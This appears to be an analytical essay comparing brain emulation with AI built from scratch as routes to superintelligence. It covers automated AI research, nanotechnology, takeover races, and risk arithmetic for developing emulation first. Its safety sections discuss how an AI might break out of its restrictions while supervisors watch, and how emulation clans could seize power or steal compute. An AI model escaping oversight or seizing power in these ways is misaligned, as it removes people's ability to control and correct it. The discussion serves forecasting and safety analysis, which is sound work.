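If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, the remaining gap in judgement might close soon. Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who estimates by extending Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with that research plausibly close to full automation by the end of the year.

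Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that its compute multipliers "build on each other" and that Claude will eventually discover them by itself. The improvements already found may build on each other without making the next one any easier to find. In Cotra's model, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because the human workforce grows no faster than before while the remaining ideas get harder to find.

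Researchers don't yet know which effect will be stronger. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed its analysis of bottlenecks from the published assessment, and an eleven-week search could easily miss a bottleneck that will appear only when research is several times faster.

Anthropic will consider its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" met when AI has plausibly made overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that this has already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning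 threshold.

### How emulations could still come first

Emulated researchers could start the second transition only if AI built from scratch remained unable to replace human researchers until emulations arrived. This could happen for technical reasons. Training on checkable tasks might never teach models good judgement about which problems to pursue, and they might still need senior scientists to direct them.

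Such AI might still be good enough to help build emulations. In her talk, Salamon raised the possibility that partial AI could produce emulations, which would then produce more sophisticated AI. Tracing neurons and fitting models to measurements are the kind of checkable tasks that present AI does well. Emulated scientists could then supply the judgement that AI lacks, each directing thousands of AI systems. They would be worth their cost only if judgement stayed very scarce, because the chips needed for one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

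Governments might also stop the development of more capable AI while allowing emulation. If anyone then broke or repealed the ban, the emulation era would probably be short, because little research would remain. The later governments imposed the ban, the less would remain. Suppose work stopped when superintelligence was five years away at the old pace. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of research input, a tenfold increase in input would cut that to about 19 months.

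Cheap hardware would help in either case, and a long pause could provide it if chip makers kept working. The world might then have enough computing power to run millions of emulations when they arrived. Shulman's challenge would apply almost as he stated it, and far less than 150 years of work would remain.

In all these cases, the obstacle to AI would have to last a long time. Schons optimistically dates the first human emulation to the late 2040s and expects it to be a generic brain without an expert's memories. METR's graders, by comparison, saw AI go from clearly inadequate to borderline at designing evaluations in one year.

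## Nanotechnology as another trigger

A new manufacturing technology could also end an emulation era. The usual candidate is atomically precise manufacturing, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s and detailed in his book *Nanosystems*. Machines the size of molecules would guide other molecules into place to build large objects with every atom where the designer wanted it. Futurists often call this "nanotechnology", but scientists now mostly use the word for work that has little to do with Drexler's proposal, such as new coatings and materials.

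Nanotechnology could affect the argument about transitions as a tool for scanning brains, a source of computing power, or an industry that copies itself. Only the last of these could start a new era without machine minds.

### Drexler's nanofactory

Drexler explained his proposal to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was looking into its risks. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) describes the mature version as a programmable factory, desktop-sized or larger, that takes in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Tiny motors and conveyors would carry the molecules through a dry enclosure and bring them together so that they bond where a design file specifies, whereas chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. Larger machines would then join the resulting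 blocks into bigger and bigger parts.

If a conveyor moves at 10 centimetres per second and carries parts one nanometre apart, 100 million parts pass each second. Drexler cautiously assumes a hundredth of that rate and still estimates that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in roughly 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), given enough energy and cooling. *Nanosystems* gives a slower doubling time for production systems of under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

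Nobody can build such a factory with present tools. Drexler proposes starting with a kind of 3D printer that is made of biological molecules and works in liquid. It would make stiffer and more capable machines, which would make others, until engineers could do without the liquid. He does not claim that the final factory could build every possible object. He also says the factory has nothing to do with "grey goo", the popular scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume the planet.

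### Reading brains and running them

Eth thinks emulation probably requires probes small enough to record activity inside a living brain's cells. Drexler estimates that a one-gigahertz computer with a few megabytes of storage could fit into a cubic micrometre, about a thousandth of the volume of a human cell. One for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would fill less than a ten-thousandth of the brain. Heat would be a bigger problem than space. If each computer used a microwatt at full speed, together they would give off 86 kilowatts, over 4,000 times as much as the brain does. To add only one watt in total, each could average only about 12,000 operations a second. That is enough to record when a neuron fires, but perhaps not to follow its chemistry.

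Simpler devices might help sooner. Drexler suggests that his early printers could make packages that enter a living cell and detect which genes are active. Such sensors could help neuroscientists work out the brain's learning rules without destroying the tissue they study. But better probes would only make the first emulation happen earlier.

Computing power would make a much greater difference. Drexler conservatively estimates that atomically precise computers would use about a millionth of the power for the same work. The 2026 memo's central estimate for one emulation is 20,000 H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each, or 14 megawatts in total. A millionth of that is 14 watts, less than a living brain uses. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because ordinary chips have become more efficient since Drexler spoke in 2015. If costs also fell a millionfold, an hour of an emulation's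 work would cost four cents instead of $40,000.

Cheaper computers would help AI built from scratch at least as much as they would help brain emulation. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, expects that field and AI to speed each other up. In its account, AI that could design nanofactory products thousands of times faster than human engineers would be useful even without the full range of human abilities, and nanofactories could make the computers to run it.

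### Factories that copy themselves

In "Total Nano Domination", a 2008 post that appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky asked why no company or country had used an early lead in computing to take over the world. Better computers help engineers design better computers, so an early lead might be expected to grow. He answered that a software company has to buy its chips and electricity from others and cannot improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper itself, so its gains compound only through the work it does in-house.

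The owner of a nanofactory would not depend on suppliers in this way. Yudkowsky wrote that the environment contains "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts" for a machine that builds with atoms. If the factory could also make solar cells, it could power itself. Its owner could then turn each improvement into more and better factories without trading with anyone. He thought someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not conquer the world with it, because nobody then could make another, but someone who received a nanofactory and a library of advanced designs might be able to.

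Yudkowsky then gave reasons to doubt that one group would suddenly take over. Suppose 100 groups are working on self-copying machines and one succeeds a week before the rest. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, has calculated that some machines of this kind could spread across the Earth in two days, but the group would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing. Self-copying would also develop gradually. A country might have machines that make 90 per cent of their own parts, then 99 per cent, and still have to buy one expensive chip. Its rivals would be close behind and would still have their nuclear missiles.

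He found this gradual development believable mainly because design remains hard even when manufacturing is easy. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet making software work still takes millions of programmers. He thought *Nanosystems* was properly cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that when a component fails, it does so visibly, immediately and without side effects.

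In a comment on Hanson's emulation scenario, Shulman expected growth to be very fast once the whole process was automatic. He wrote that an automated nanotechnology industry could expand into the unused minerals and energy on Earth and in the rest of the solar system, "perhaps with doubling times of significantly less than a week". If a one-tonne factory doubled every week, it would take 40 doublings, or about nine months, to match the weight of everything people have built, which is about a trillion tonnes.

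Shulman did not say how he reached his figure, and a rough calculation suggests that energy would be the tightest limit. Extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules, and Drexler suggests that real processes might use five or ten times the theoretical minimum. At five times the minimum, a square metre of solar panel averaging 50 watts would take 38 days to collect the energy for one kilogram. To double in a week, the industry could therefore weigh no more than about 200 grams for each square metre of panel, including its factories. Very light materials might make this possible. A solar-powered industry that doubled every 17 minutes would have to weigh about a third of a gram per square metre, so Drexler's fastest figure for how quickly a factory could work is not a guide to how quickly an economy could grow.

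### Leads of one day and fifty minutes

In the rest of his post, Yudkowsky supposes that the world gets through this period safely. In this scenario, many countries have nanotechnology, none dominates, and they are now racing to emulate human brains.

One country produces the first emulations fit to do research, a day before its rivals, whose emulations still suffer from seizures and memory faults. The working emulations have a few problems too, but they can work on fixing them. Nanocomputers run them at 10,000 times human speed. In the first hour, they experience about a year and raise their speed to 100,000 times human speed. In the second, they experience about ten years, reach a million times human speed and begin to make themselves more intelligent. At that speed, they would experience another 2,500 years in the rest of the day.

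The scenario depends on fast computers being available before emulations are. Yudkowsky says that if the first good emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead would give no special advantage. The scenario also depends on a tenfold speed-up within an hour, which would have to come from better software, spare computers or new hardware. A factory that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself could finish three rounds of copying in an hour, but one that took 10,000 seconds could not finish any. Testing would not cause much delay, because an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would experience a month in about four minutes.

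In the other scenario, every country already has emulated researchers running at 10,000 times human speed. One country finds a way to make them think 50 per cent faster, and is the only one to have it for fifty minutes. In that time, its rivals' emulations experience almost a year, and the leader's get about half a year more, which they use to find two more improvements of the same size. Together, the three improvements would make them 3.4 times as fast as they were at the start.

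The fifty-minute lead matters only if the country keeps its discovery secret, can use it at once, and relies mostly on its own research. Yudkowsky grants that if most of a country's progress came from discoveries made elsewhere, a local advantage of 50 per cent would not grow much. Countries could also agree to share everything, but each would have to trust that none of the others was hiding a trick that made emulations ten times faster.

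He used the two scenarios to show that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own manufacturing and research. At present, a laboratory demonstration of a better chip has little effect until someone builds a factory to produce it. If competitors could rebuild their equipment at once, the same demonstration might cause a military crisis. He did not believe either scenario would happen, because he expected someone to find AI by brute force on nanocomputers first, using enormous computing power to make up for a lack of understanding.

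Hanson asked whether the one-day-lead scenario required one team to double its production in much less than a day and outbuild all its rivals. Yudkowsky replied that production was not the main issue. He guessed that about a cubic metre of nanocomputers, using a megawatt of electricity, could run enough emulations to outnumber a group of biological researchers. At 14 watts per emulation, a megawatt would support about 70,000 at human speed, or seven at 10,000 times human speed. A country could have that much hardware without a self-copying factory, so the sudden lead comes mainly from computing power.

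### Hanson on self-sufficiency

Hanson had criticised this sort of scenario long before the debate, in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999). He argued that the worldwide division of labour has made people rich and that they are unlikely to give it up soon. He thought futurists kept imagining self-sufficient systems because humans evolved in small tribes that produced almost everything they needed. For example, many futurists expect independent colonies in space, although hardly anyone wants colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, which would be easier to build.

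Hanson applies this to Drexler in the selections that he and Yudkowsky reprint. Besides placing atoms precisely, a self-sufficient factory has to control quality, dispose of waste and recover from errors without human help. Hanson thought this would require much more advanced AI than existed at the time. He accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but thought trading groups were too, and remained far ahead.

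Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. He expected a nanofactory to become more like the inside of a computer chip than like an ordinary factory, with a few technicians looking after larger and larger systems. A chip performs too many operations for anyone to check each one, so its makers have to ensure that the operations are reliable. Hanson answered that automated production need not be local. Different groups could automate different stages and ship parts to each other.

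He developed the point in a later post, "Whither Manufacturing?". People in the 1970s expected to share computers but got personal ones instead, and Hanson thought this had misled people into imagining a nanofactory the size of a refrigerator in every home. Large plants often produce more cheaply. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output rises roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so one with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. Small local plants save on transport and can offer more variety. Hanson expected the balance between large and small plants to depend on many factors, including regulation and how well producers can protect their designs.

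His rule about size might not apply to the core of a nanofactory. Its output would come from huge numbers of identical devices, and twice as many would probably cost twice as much. But someone would still have to refine the raw materials and treat the waste, and big plants might do that more cheaply. Hanson also said in 2008 that computing was becoming less local, and that has continued, with most large AI models now running in a small number of data centres.

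In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a 2003 post to a futurist mailing list, Hanson granted that full self-reproduction could give its first developer a large and sudden cost advantage. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about whether anyone would reach full self-reproduction in one jump, and about how much a factory would lose by doing without the rest of the economy.

### Slow progress in the laboratory

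Supporters of atomically precise manufacturing have expected it much too soon. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder (2005) thought a general-purpose version might exist by 2010, likely would by 2015 and "almost certainly" would by 2020.

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a brief June 2015 review, found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible even in principle. A US National Academy of Sciences report had identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Its criticism seems aimed at Drexler's earlier idea of tiny mobile assemblers, so it may not apply to factories.

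GiveWell's interviewees mostly found some form of the technology plausible. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought a decade might be enough with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The three other scientists expected it to take longer. One of them, the physicist Richard Jones, doubted that engineers could get from soft biological machines to hard ones, as Drexler's plan requires. At the time, the United States was spending over $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology but had no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing.

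Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had organised a more direct attempt in the early 2000s. Their Nanofactory Collaboration planned to build with diamond, which is stiff enough to hold atoms in exact positions, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool is too small to grip the atoms, so it has to bond with them chemically, then break that bond without pulling them off the surface again. In one simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind in four out of five attempts. In a later, more detailed simulation it succeeded every time, but two such tools would stick together if their tips touched.

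Nobody in the collaboration got far enough to find out which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, the collaboration's only experimental team, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poor images. Without a clear image of the surface, the group could not have told whether a placement had worked. It then moved to silicon, where it operated an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force alone. In 1990, researchers at IBM had written the company's name in xenon atoms using a scanning probe, the kind of microscope that can push single atoms around. In 2023, Moriarty said that nobody had yet used one to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

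Chemists working in liquid have done better. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down when the acidity of the liquid changes. Another group folded DNA into a device that targeted tumours in mice. These results support Drexler's decision to start with biological materials, but they don't resolve Jones's doubt. Soft molecules bend and jostle, so each operation succeeds only some of the time, and a factory made of them would need constant repair, as a living cell does. Such a factory might be useful without approaching the speeds that *Nanosystems* describes.

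### Emulated chemists

Emulated chemists would also have had to wait for Moriarty's microscope. When a probe's tip loses its shape on diamond, researchers have to move it to a metal sample, restore it and bring it back. Thinking faster doesn't shorten this process, so Amdahl's law would limit the emulations' advantage.

Simulations would replace only some of the experiments. Chemists can solve the equations of quantum chemistry exactly only for the smallest systems, so they use approximations for larger ones and check them against measurements. High-quality simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, however fast the chemist thinks.

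A large budget would help more than speed. Emulations could run thousands of microscopes at once and try many materials besides diamond. But they could not work on all the steps of Drexler's plan at the same time, because each generation of tools has to make the next. If there were ten generations and each took six months in the laboratory, the first nanofactory would take five years however many emulations worked on it. Forethought similarly suggests that some research fields may speed up only after robots have built much more equipment for experiments.

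The waits would probably get shorter towards the end, because small machines work faster than large ones. Drexler's mature devices would perform a million operations a second. Emulations could also use the early years to design what the factories would make. Drexler thinks hard systems will be simpler to design than soft ones, and recommends preparing a design language, a catalogue of parts, and plans for computers and solar cells before anyone can manufacture them. Emulations could spend subjective centuries on this. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive gradually mainly because it is difficult to design. If emulations had already done the design work, development might be slow for several years and then abrupt. Many of the designs would still fail, because debugging them requires working hardware.

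### Bostrom's preferred order

GiveWell considers cheap weapons the most serious danger of atomically precise manufacturing. A small group with very little equipment might mass-produce new types of drone or centrifuges for enriching uranium. Countries might start an arms race or attack a rival that was about to get the technology.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that there is reason to want superintelligence before nanotechnology. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect them from a superintelligence that turned out badly. Humanity would therefore have to survive both transitions if nanotechnology came first, but only the transition to superintelligence if that came first.

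Bostrom adds that the argument assumes superintelligence would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe if superintelligence comes first and a 72 per cent chance if nanotechnology does. Developing nanotechnology first would be safer only if the extra time reduced the risk from superintelligence to below about 11 per cent.

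Nanotechnology might increase that risk instead. Bostrom thinks faster progress in hardware is probably undesirable, partly because it would let people create AI with less understanding of how it works. Yudkowsky fears an extreme case of this, in which people create AI by brute force on nanocomputers. But people might be able to control nanotechnology without help from a superintelligence. Drexler proposes factories that can make only a narrow range of products and that users could not easily convert to make weapons. If governments could ensure that nobody built any other kind, Bostrom's argument for hurrying superintelligence would be weaker.

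### Whether nanotechnology could start an era by itself

A self-copying industry that doubled every week would outgrow the emulation economy Hanson describes, so it would qualify as a new era even if nobody built a superintelligence. But it could start that era by itself only if people automated a whole industry without machines that could also do most other work. Hanson doubted that this was possible, and AI has since progressed far faster than nanofactories. AI that could run every stage of a nanofactory could probably also run ordinary factories and much of research.

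Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first, then to run factories in which robots make more robots. Nanotechnology would come last, when the economy was already growing extremely fast, and would speed up a transition that AI had started.

Cheap computing could come much earlier than a self-copying industry. A plant that made only processors could buy refined materials from ordinary suppliers, employ human technicians and make none of its own parts. It would still change how many emulations people could run and how fast. Nanotechnology is therefore more likely to matter to the argument about transitions because of computing power than because of manufacturing. Even this effect would be smaller now than it looked in 2008, because developers have built AI that does research using ordinary chips.

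Nanotechnology could matter more if governments halted AI development but allowed chemistry research. Nanocomputers would make emulations affordable and let a small group with a modest power supply run banned AI projects that now require a large, conspicuous data centre.

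## Whether emulation first would make superintelligence safer

Emulations, like nanotechnology, would add a danger on the way to superintelligence without removing the danger of superintelligence itself. Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology therefore seems to apply to emulations too. But emulations could help build superintelligent AI. If they did so more carefully than biological researchers would, developing emulations first might lower the total risk of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines with other goals.

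### Bostrom's three possible advantages

*Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's discussion of three ways emulations might be safer than AI built from scratch. He finds a problem with each.

People know a lot about how human minds perform, so an emulation might surprise them less than a new kind of mind would. This advantage applies only to an unaltered emulation, because nobody knows how a modified one would behave. On the other hand, AI designers can try to make a system easy to understand, which evolution did not do for the brain.

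An emulation might also inherit human values. But preserving a person's values could require a more accurate copy than preserving her ability to work. A company might create an emulated engineer who writes excellent software but has lost much of her compassion, and not notice because it tests only the software she writes. Even a perfect copy would have human faults, and Bostrom is not sure that human nature is a good template.

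Finally, emulations might make the transition slower, giving people more time to respond. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests two possible reasons. Emulations would use computing power less efficiently than AI could, so there would be less of a hardware overhang. They would also surpass humans only in speed and number, whereas AI might combine all the available computers into one enormous mind. But a slower transition would make several competing powers more likely to emerge, which he thinks would be bad.

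*Superintelligence 27* adds that emulation might instead arrive unusually abruptly, because an emulation could be useless while it lacks one essential part and able to do almost any human job once that part is added.

### A milder second transition

Even if emulations arrived safely, someone would probably later build AI from scratch, which Bostrom expects to be more powerful in the end. He gives several reasons why this second transition might be less dangerous than going straight to AI.

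If emulation came first, the arrival of superintelligent AI would be less explosive, because the world would already have many fast minds. The AI would also probably be easier to control if its supervisors were closer to it in ability. For example, if an AI needed a day to break out of its restrictions, biological supervisors would have a day to notice, while emulated supervisors running a thousand times faster would experience that day as nearly three years. At the 2026 memo's limit of five times human speed, they would experience it as five days.

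The group that developed emulations first might also increase its lead over its rivals, and could then develop AI with less pressure to hurry.

Bostrom concludes that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that the total risk is unclear once the second transition is included. He finds the case for promoting emulation stronger for people who doubt that humans can learn to control AI, who worry less about brain-inspired AI, or who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. A modest push can change which technology comes first when the two are close, but AI is now far ahead, so the last condition looks much less plausible than it did in 2014.

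### Turning four years into four thousand

Salamon is more optimistic. She worries that developers in an arms race would neglect safety to save time, but thinks fast emulations could give the leading project more time for safety work. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country did. If a project with a similar lead could run emulated researchers a thousand times faster than humans, they would have four thousand years of thinking time to make AI safe before a rival caught up.

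Whether emulation first would make superintelligence safer depends on how fast the emulated researchers run and how far ahead of its rivals their project is. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give the researchers 20 years of working time. Hanson expected the nearest rival to be at most a year behind, which would give them at most five years.

The project would also have to use its lead to work on safety. Faster researchers could also make AI more capable, and their employer might prefer that. Salamon's partial answer is that computers would seem slower to a fast emulation, so it could keep better track of the AI programs it was testing. She cites Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so for them the minimum would stop dropping.

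The same effect would favour research that consists mostly of thinking over research that needs long computer runs. If safety depended mainly on theory, safety research would gain more than AI development would. But if safety researchers had to train and study large models, they would have to wait for computers just as AI developers would.

Salamon also thinks an organisation of emulations could be more reliable than its individual members. It could restart an emulated person from the same saved state, test her repeatedly, and give her a narrow, carefully designed role. Because emulations would resemble humans, people could plan such safeguards before the technology existed. Salamon compares the result to a panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and accepts that moral objections might prevent it. Saad (2025) argues that people should consider the moral ramifications of how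 emulations are developed, and should do so well before any exist.

She also warns that a clan of copies might take over through economic power or hacking, that competition might gradually eliminate human values, and that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. On balance, she thinks emulation would probably improve humanity's chances. She is least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, since better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-inspired AI.

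### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth replies to Bostrom's argument about two transitions. He agrees that AI built from scratch would follow emulation and that this second transition would be the more dangerous one, so he judges emulation mainly by how it would change that transition.

He expects emulations themselves to arrive fairly safely. AI designers have to work out how to specify values such as fairness, whereas a good emulation would already have them. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. One dangerous emulation would be much less threatening than a dangerous superintelligence, since billions of beings with human-level intelligence already exist and none has taken over. The brain's tangled design would make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly, so people would probably have time to stop it.

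Eth also thinks the brain is resilient enough to tolerate small errors. This is less convincing for errors in the learning rules, as the effects of common drugs show. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might pass a screening interview and then change over the following months.

Eth's case for a safer second transition starts with who would be emulated. While the technology was new, public debate would probably favour unusually intelligent and ethical people, who could work on AI safety. In Hanson's competitive economy, employers would instead select for profit. Eth still finds some comfort in Hanson's forecast, which suggests that typical emulations would make fewer mistakes, cooperate better and prepare more for disasters than people do now. But he acknowledges that companies under competitive pressure might treat safeguards as a luxury.

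Emulations might also help teach AI human values. Developers can train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, and fast emulations could supply far more judgements in the same time. Another proposal is to connect an AI to a human brain, which would provide the AI's motives. Engineers could connect an emulated brain more easily than a living one, and it might think fast enough to keep up with the AI.

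Eth plots safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. On his curve, AI built from scratch is unlike the brain and moderately safe. Brain-inspired AI is the least safe, because it would be as hard to understand as a brain but lack a brain's built-in compassion. Emulation is the safest. He therefore supports speeding up emulation only if this does not make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first.

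The left side of the curve may be too high for today's AI. Eth wrote in 2017 about AI whose algorithms programmers would devise themselves. Modern language models learn most of their behaviour from data, and their developers cannot explain much of what happens inside them. Brain-inspired AI might still be more dangerous, but perhaps by less than he thought.

### Fast computers, theft and first strikes

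Salamon's argument works best if computers are already very fast when emulations arrive. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues almost the opposite, that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Getting both benefits is hard, because hardware that gives the leading project a thousand years to think could also give it a sudden and overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

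They also suggest, with less confidence, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More people would then have scans ready when emulation first worked, so the initial population of emulations would be larger, and a single person's copies would presumably find it harder to dominate.

Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if attackers can easily steal it. A thief could run more copies of himself on the stolen machines, and could also copy or alter the emulations already there. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open science and open-source software for emulation research, but warn that openness could be more dangerous if computers cannot be made secure.

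Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described further risks in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*. People with dangerous personalities might gain power by becoming emulations. Groups of emulations might attack each other pre-emptively out of fear, and the conflict could escalate. Competition might favour emulations that did nothing but work, or that were unusually aggressive. Even without violence, those that copied themselves most might eventually own everything.

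He also explained why past human failures to take over the world may not be reassuring. A billionaire who leads badly cannot easily turn money into power, because organisations are hard to manage. An emulation could instead spend money on more copies of itself, all with the same aims, so a thousand times the resources might give it a thousand times the capacity.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that emulations would be so vulnerable in a war that a few large bombs could destroy the whole population. The article calls the balance of risks "murky" and says there is a case for delaying the research until people understand it better, though brain research has many other uses.

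### Comparing the risks

A simple formula shows what these arguments have to establish. Let a be the risk of catastrophe from going straight to AI built from scratch. Let b be the risk from the arrival of emulations, and c the risk from the later transition to AI if the world survives the first. The chance of surviving both is (1 − b)(1 − c), so emulation first is safer if

1 − (1 − b)(1 − c) < a.

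Suppose, for illustration, that a is 20 per cent, b is 8 per cent and c is 10 per cent. The total risk with emulation first is then 17.2 per cent, slightly below a. If emulations did nothing to make AI safer, c would also be 20 per cent and the total would rise to 26.4 per cent.

The next table shows how much emulations would have to reduce the later risk to offset the risk they brought, with *a* held at 20 per cent.

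| Risk from the arrival of emulations (b) | Later AI risk (c) must be below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18.4% |
| 8% | 13.0% |
| 15% | 5.9% |

Eth in effect argues that b is small, so even a modest improvement in AI safety would be enough to offset it. Eckersley's list of dangers suggests a higher value. If b is 15 per cent, emulations would have to remove about 70 per cent of the risk from AI to break even.

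The attempt might also produce brain-inspired AI instead. If that carried a 30 per cent risk and had a probability p of arriving in place of emulation, the expected risk would be

0.30p + 0.172(1 − p).

This is below 20 per cent only if p is less than about 22 per cent. If brain-inspired AI carried a risk of 25 per cent, the limit on p would be about 36 per cent.

Today, a push for emulation would most likely not change which technology comes first, and the risk would stay at 20 per cent. Otherwise, the push could lead to either emulation or brain-inspired AI coming first. With the original figures, emulation first reduces the risk by 2.8 percentage points and brain-inspired AI first raises it by 10, so the push would help only if emulation were at least 3.6 times as likely a result as brain-inspired AI. If there were a 90 per cent chance of no change and a 5 per cent chance of each of these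 two results, the push would raise the total risk slightly, to 20.4 per cent.

Most people who know the field disagree about p. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that a true emulation would be well worth its risks, but that a project would probably do harm if it solved between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems of emulation. In Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene conclude that emulation research may not help AI much, because emulating a brain need not require understanding its algorithms.

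### Too late and too expensive

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that this comparison hardly matters, because emulations will not arrive before human-level AI. It forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, with the first human emulation a year or more later. By then, AI would be much cheaper than emulations for almost any work.

Emulations would therefore have to offer something that other AI could not. The memo considers four possibilities: a particular person's identity and expertise, human values, abilities with known limits, and public trust. It quickly rejects the last two, because engineers could design an AI with known limits more easily than they could copy a brain, and biological humans with AI tools could supervise important decisions at much lower cost.

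The most common proposal is to copy trusted people and have the copies work on AI safety or oversee AI during a critical period. This would be expensive and cause delay, and someone would have to agree to die, at least temporarily, for the scan. The emulation would also have to remain faithful for as long as the work lasted.

According to the memo, such a person probably wouldn't be more trustworthy than an AI, because developers can inspect a language model's internal states and will have put far more effort into designing and testing it. This argument is only partly convincing, because the operators of an emulation could also record every neuron, though they would struggle to interpret the recordings. The memo's stronger objection is that nobody knows whether even a perfect copy of a good person would remain trustworthy after becoming software, gaining unusual power and perhaps meeting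 thousands of copies of herself.

A more ambitious plan is to make an emulation gradually more intelligent until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. Everyone would meanwhile have to stop improving other AI, even though that AI would already be better and easier to improve. The effects of altering a brain would also be hard to interpret.

The third use would need far fewer emulations. Researchers could study a single emulation as a working example of human values and use what they learned to design safer AI. But one person might be unrepresentative, and each additional person would have to undergo a destructive scan. Researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned much about human values from human writing. An emulation might show how someone's values would develop over centuries of reflection, which no interview can do, but that development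 is also the hardest behaviour to reproduce, speed up or check.

### If governments halted AI

The memo makes an exception for a world that recognises the danger of AI and stops developing it. Emulations would then have time to mature without competition from steadily improving AI, and trusted copies might be worth pursuing. The memo estimates a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, given that, a 10 per cent chance of a political situation that permits a global moratorium, for a combined chance of 1 per cent.

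It then asks whether spending money now would help in that world. It estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI would bring the first emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days. This would matter only if the moratorium collapsed during those nine days. Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, an emulation takes T months to build, and the money saves Δ months. The chance that the money makes the difference is approximately

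h · Δ · e^(−hT).

The money would not matter if the moratorium were very stable, since it would last long enough anyway, or very unstable, since it would still collapse too early. The chance that the money matters is greatest when h = 1/T, meaning the moratorium lasts on average as long as the emulation takes to build. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, this maximum is 0.9 per cent. The memo uses 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

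Finally, it assumes generously that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The benefit of the $100 million is then

0.01 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three in a million. The memo considers this probably not worth the money. Smaller sums do better, because $10 million would save half as much time for a tenth of the price, while $1 billion would save only half a month. The memo also expects $100 million of emulation research to bring human-level AI about a day closer, and that cost would apply whether or not a moratorium followed.

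The calculation assumes that governments stop AI only when it is good enough to help build an emulation in a year, but they might stop it earlier. If emulation then took 20 years and early funding saved one of those years, the funding would have at most a 1.8 per cent chance of making the difference, only twice the memo's figure. The result depends much more on the 1 per cent chance of a moratorium in which emulations are useful. Someone who put that chance at 20 per cent would value the research 20 times as highly.

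Emulation could also affect whether a moratorium lasts. Governments might find it easier to give up advanced AI if they had another route to some of its benefits. The memo does not account for this. But emulated researchers could make the moratorium easier to break.

### Replies from supporters

Eon, a company that sells the idea of uploading, has made the most confident case that emulation would make superintelligence safer. In 2026, its *Upload the Human* called a digital human "aligned by definition", meaning that its goals are compatible with those of humans, and called uploading "the only credible path to aligned superintelligence". The first claim is too strong, because an exact copy of a ruthless person would be just as ruthless, and a copy of a kind person might not be kind if it were even slightly inexact. Eon would also have to make its emulations superintelligent without changing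 their values, which is the difficult part of the plan.

Eon Systems plans to charge $7 million for an upload in its second year and $100,000 in its sixth. At the memo's central estimate, $7 million would pay for about a week of running one emulation, excluding scanning. Eon hopes to settle the debate, and its listed advisers include Sandberg and Hanson, who helped shape it.

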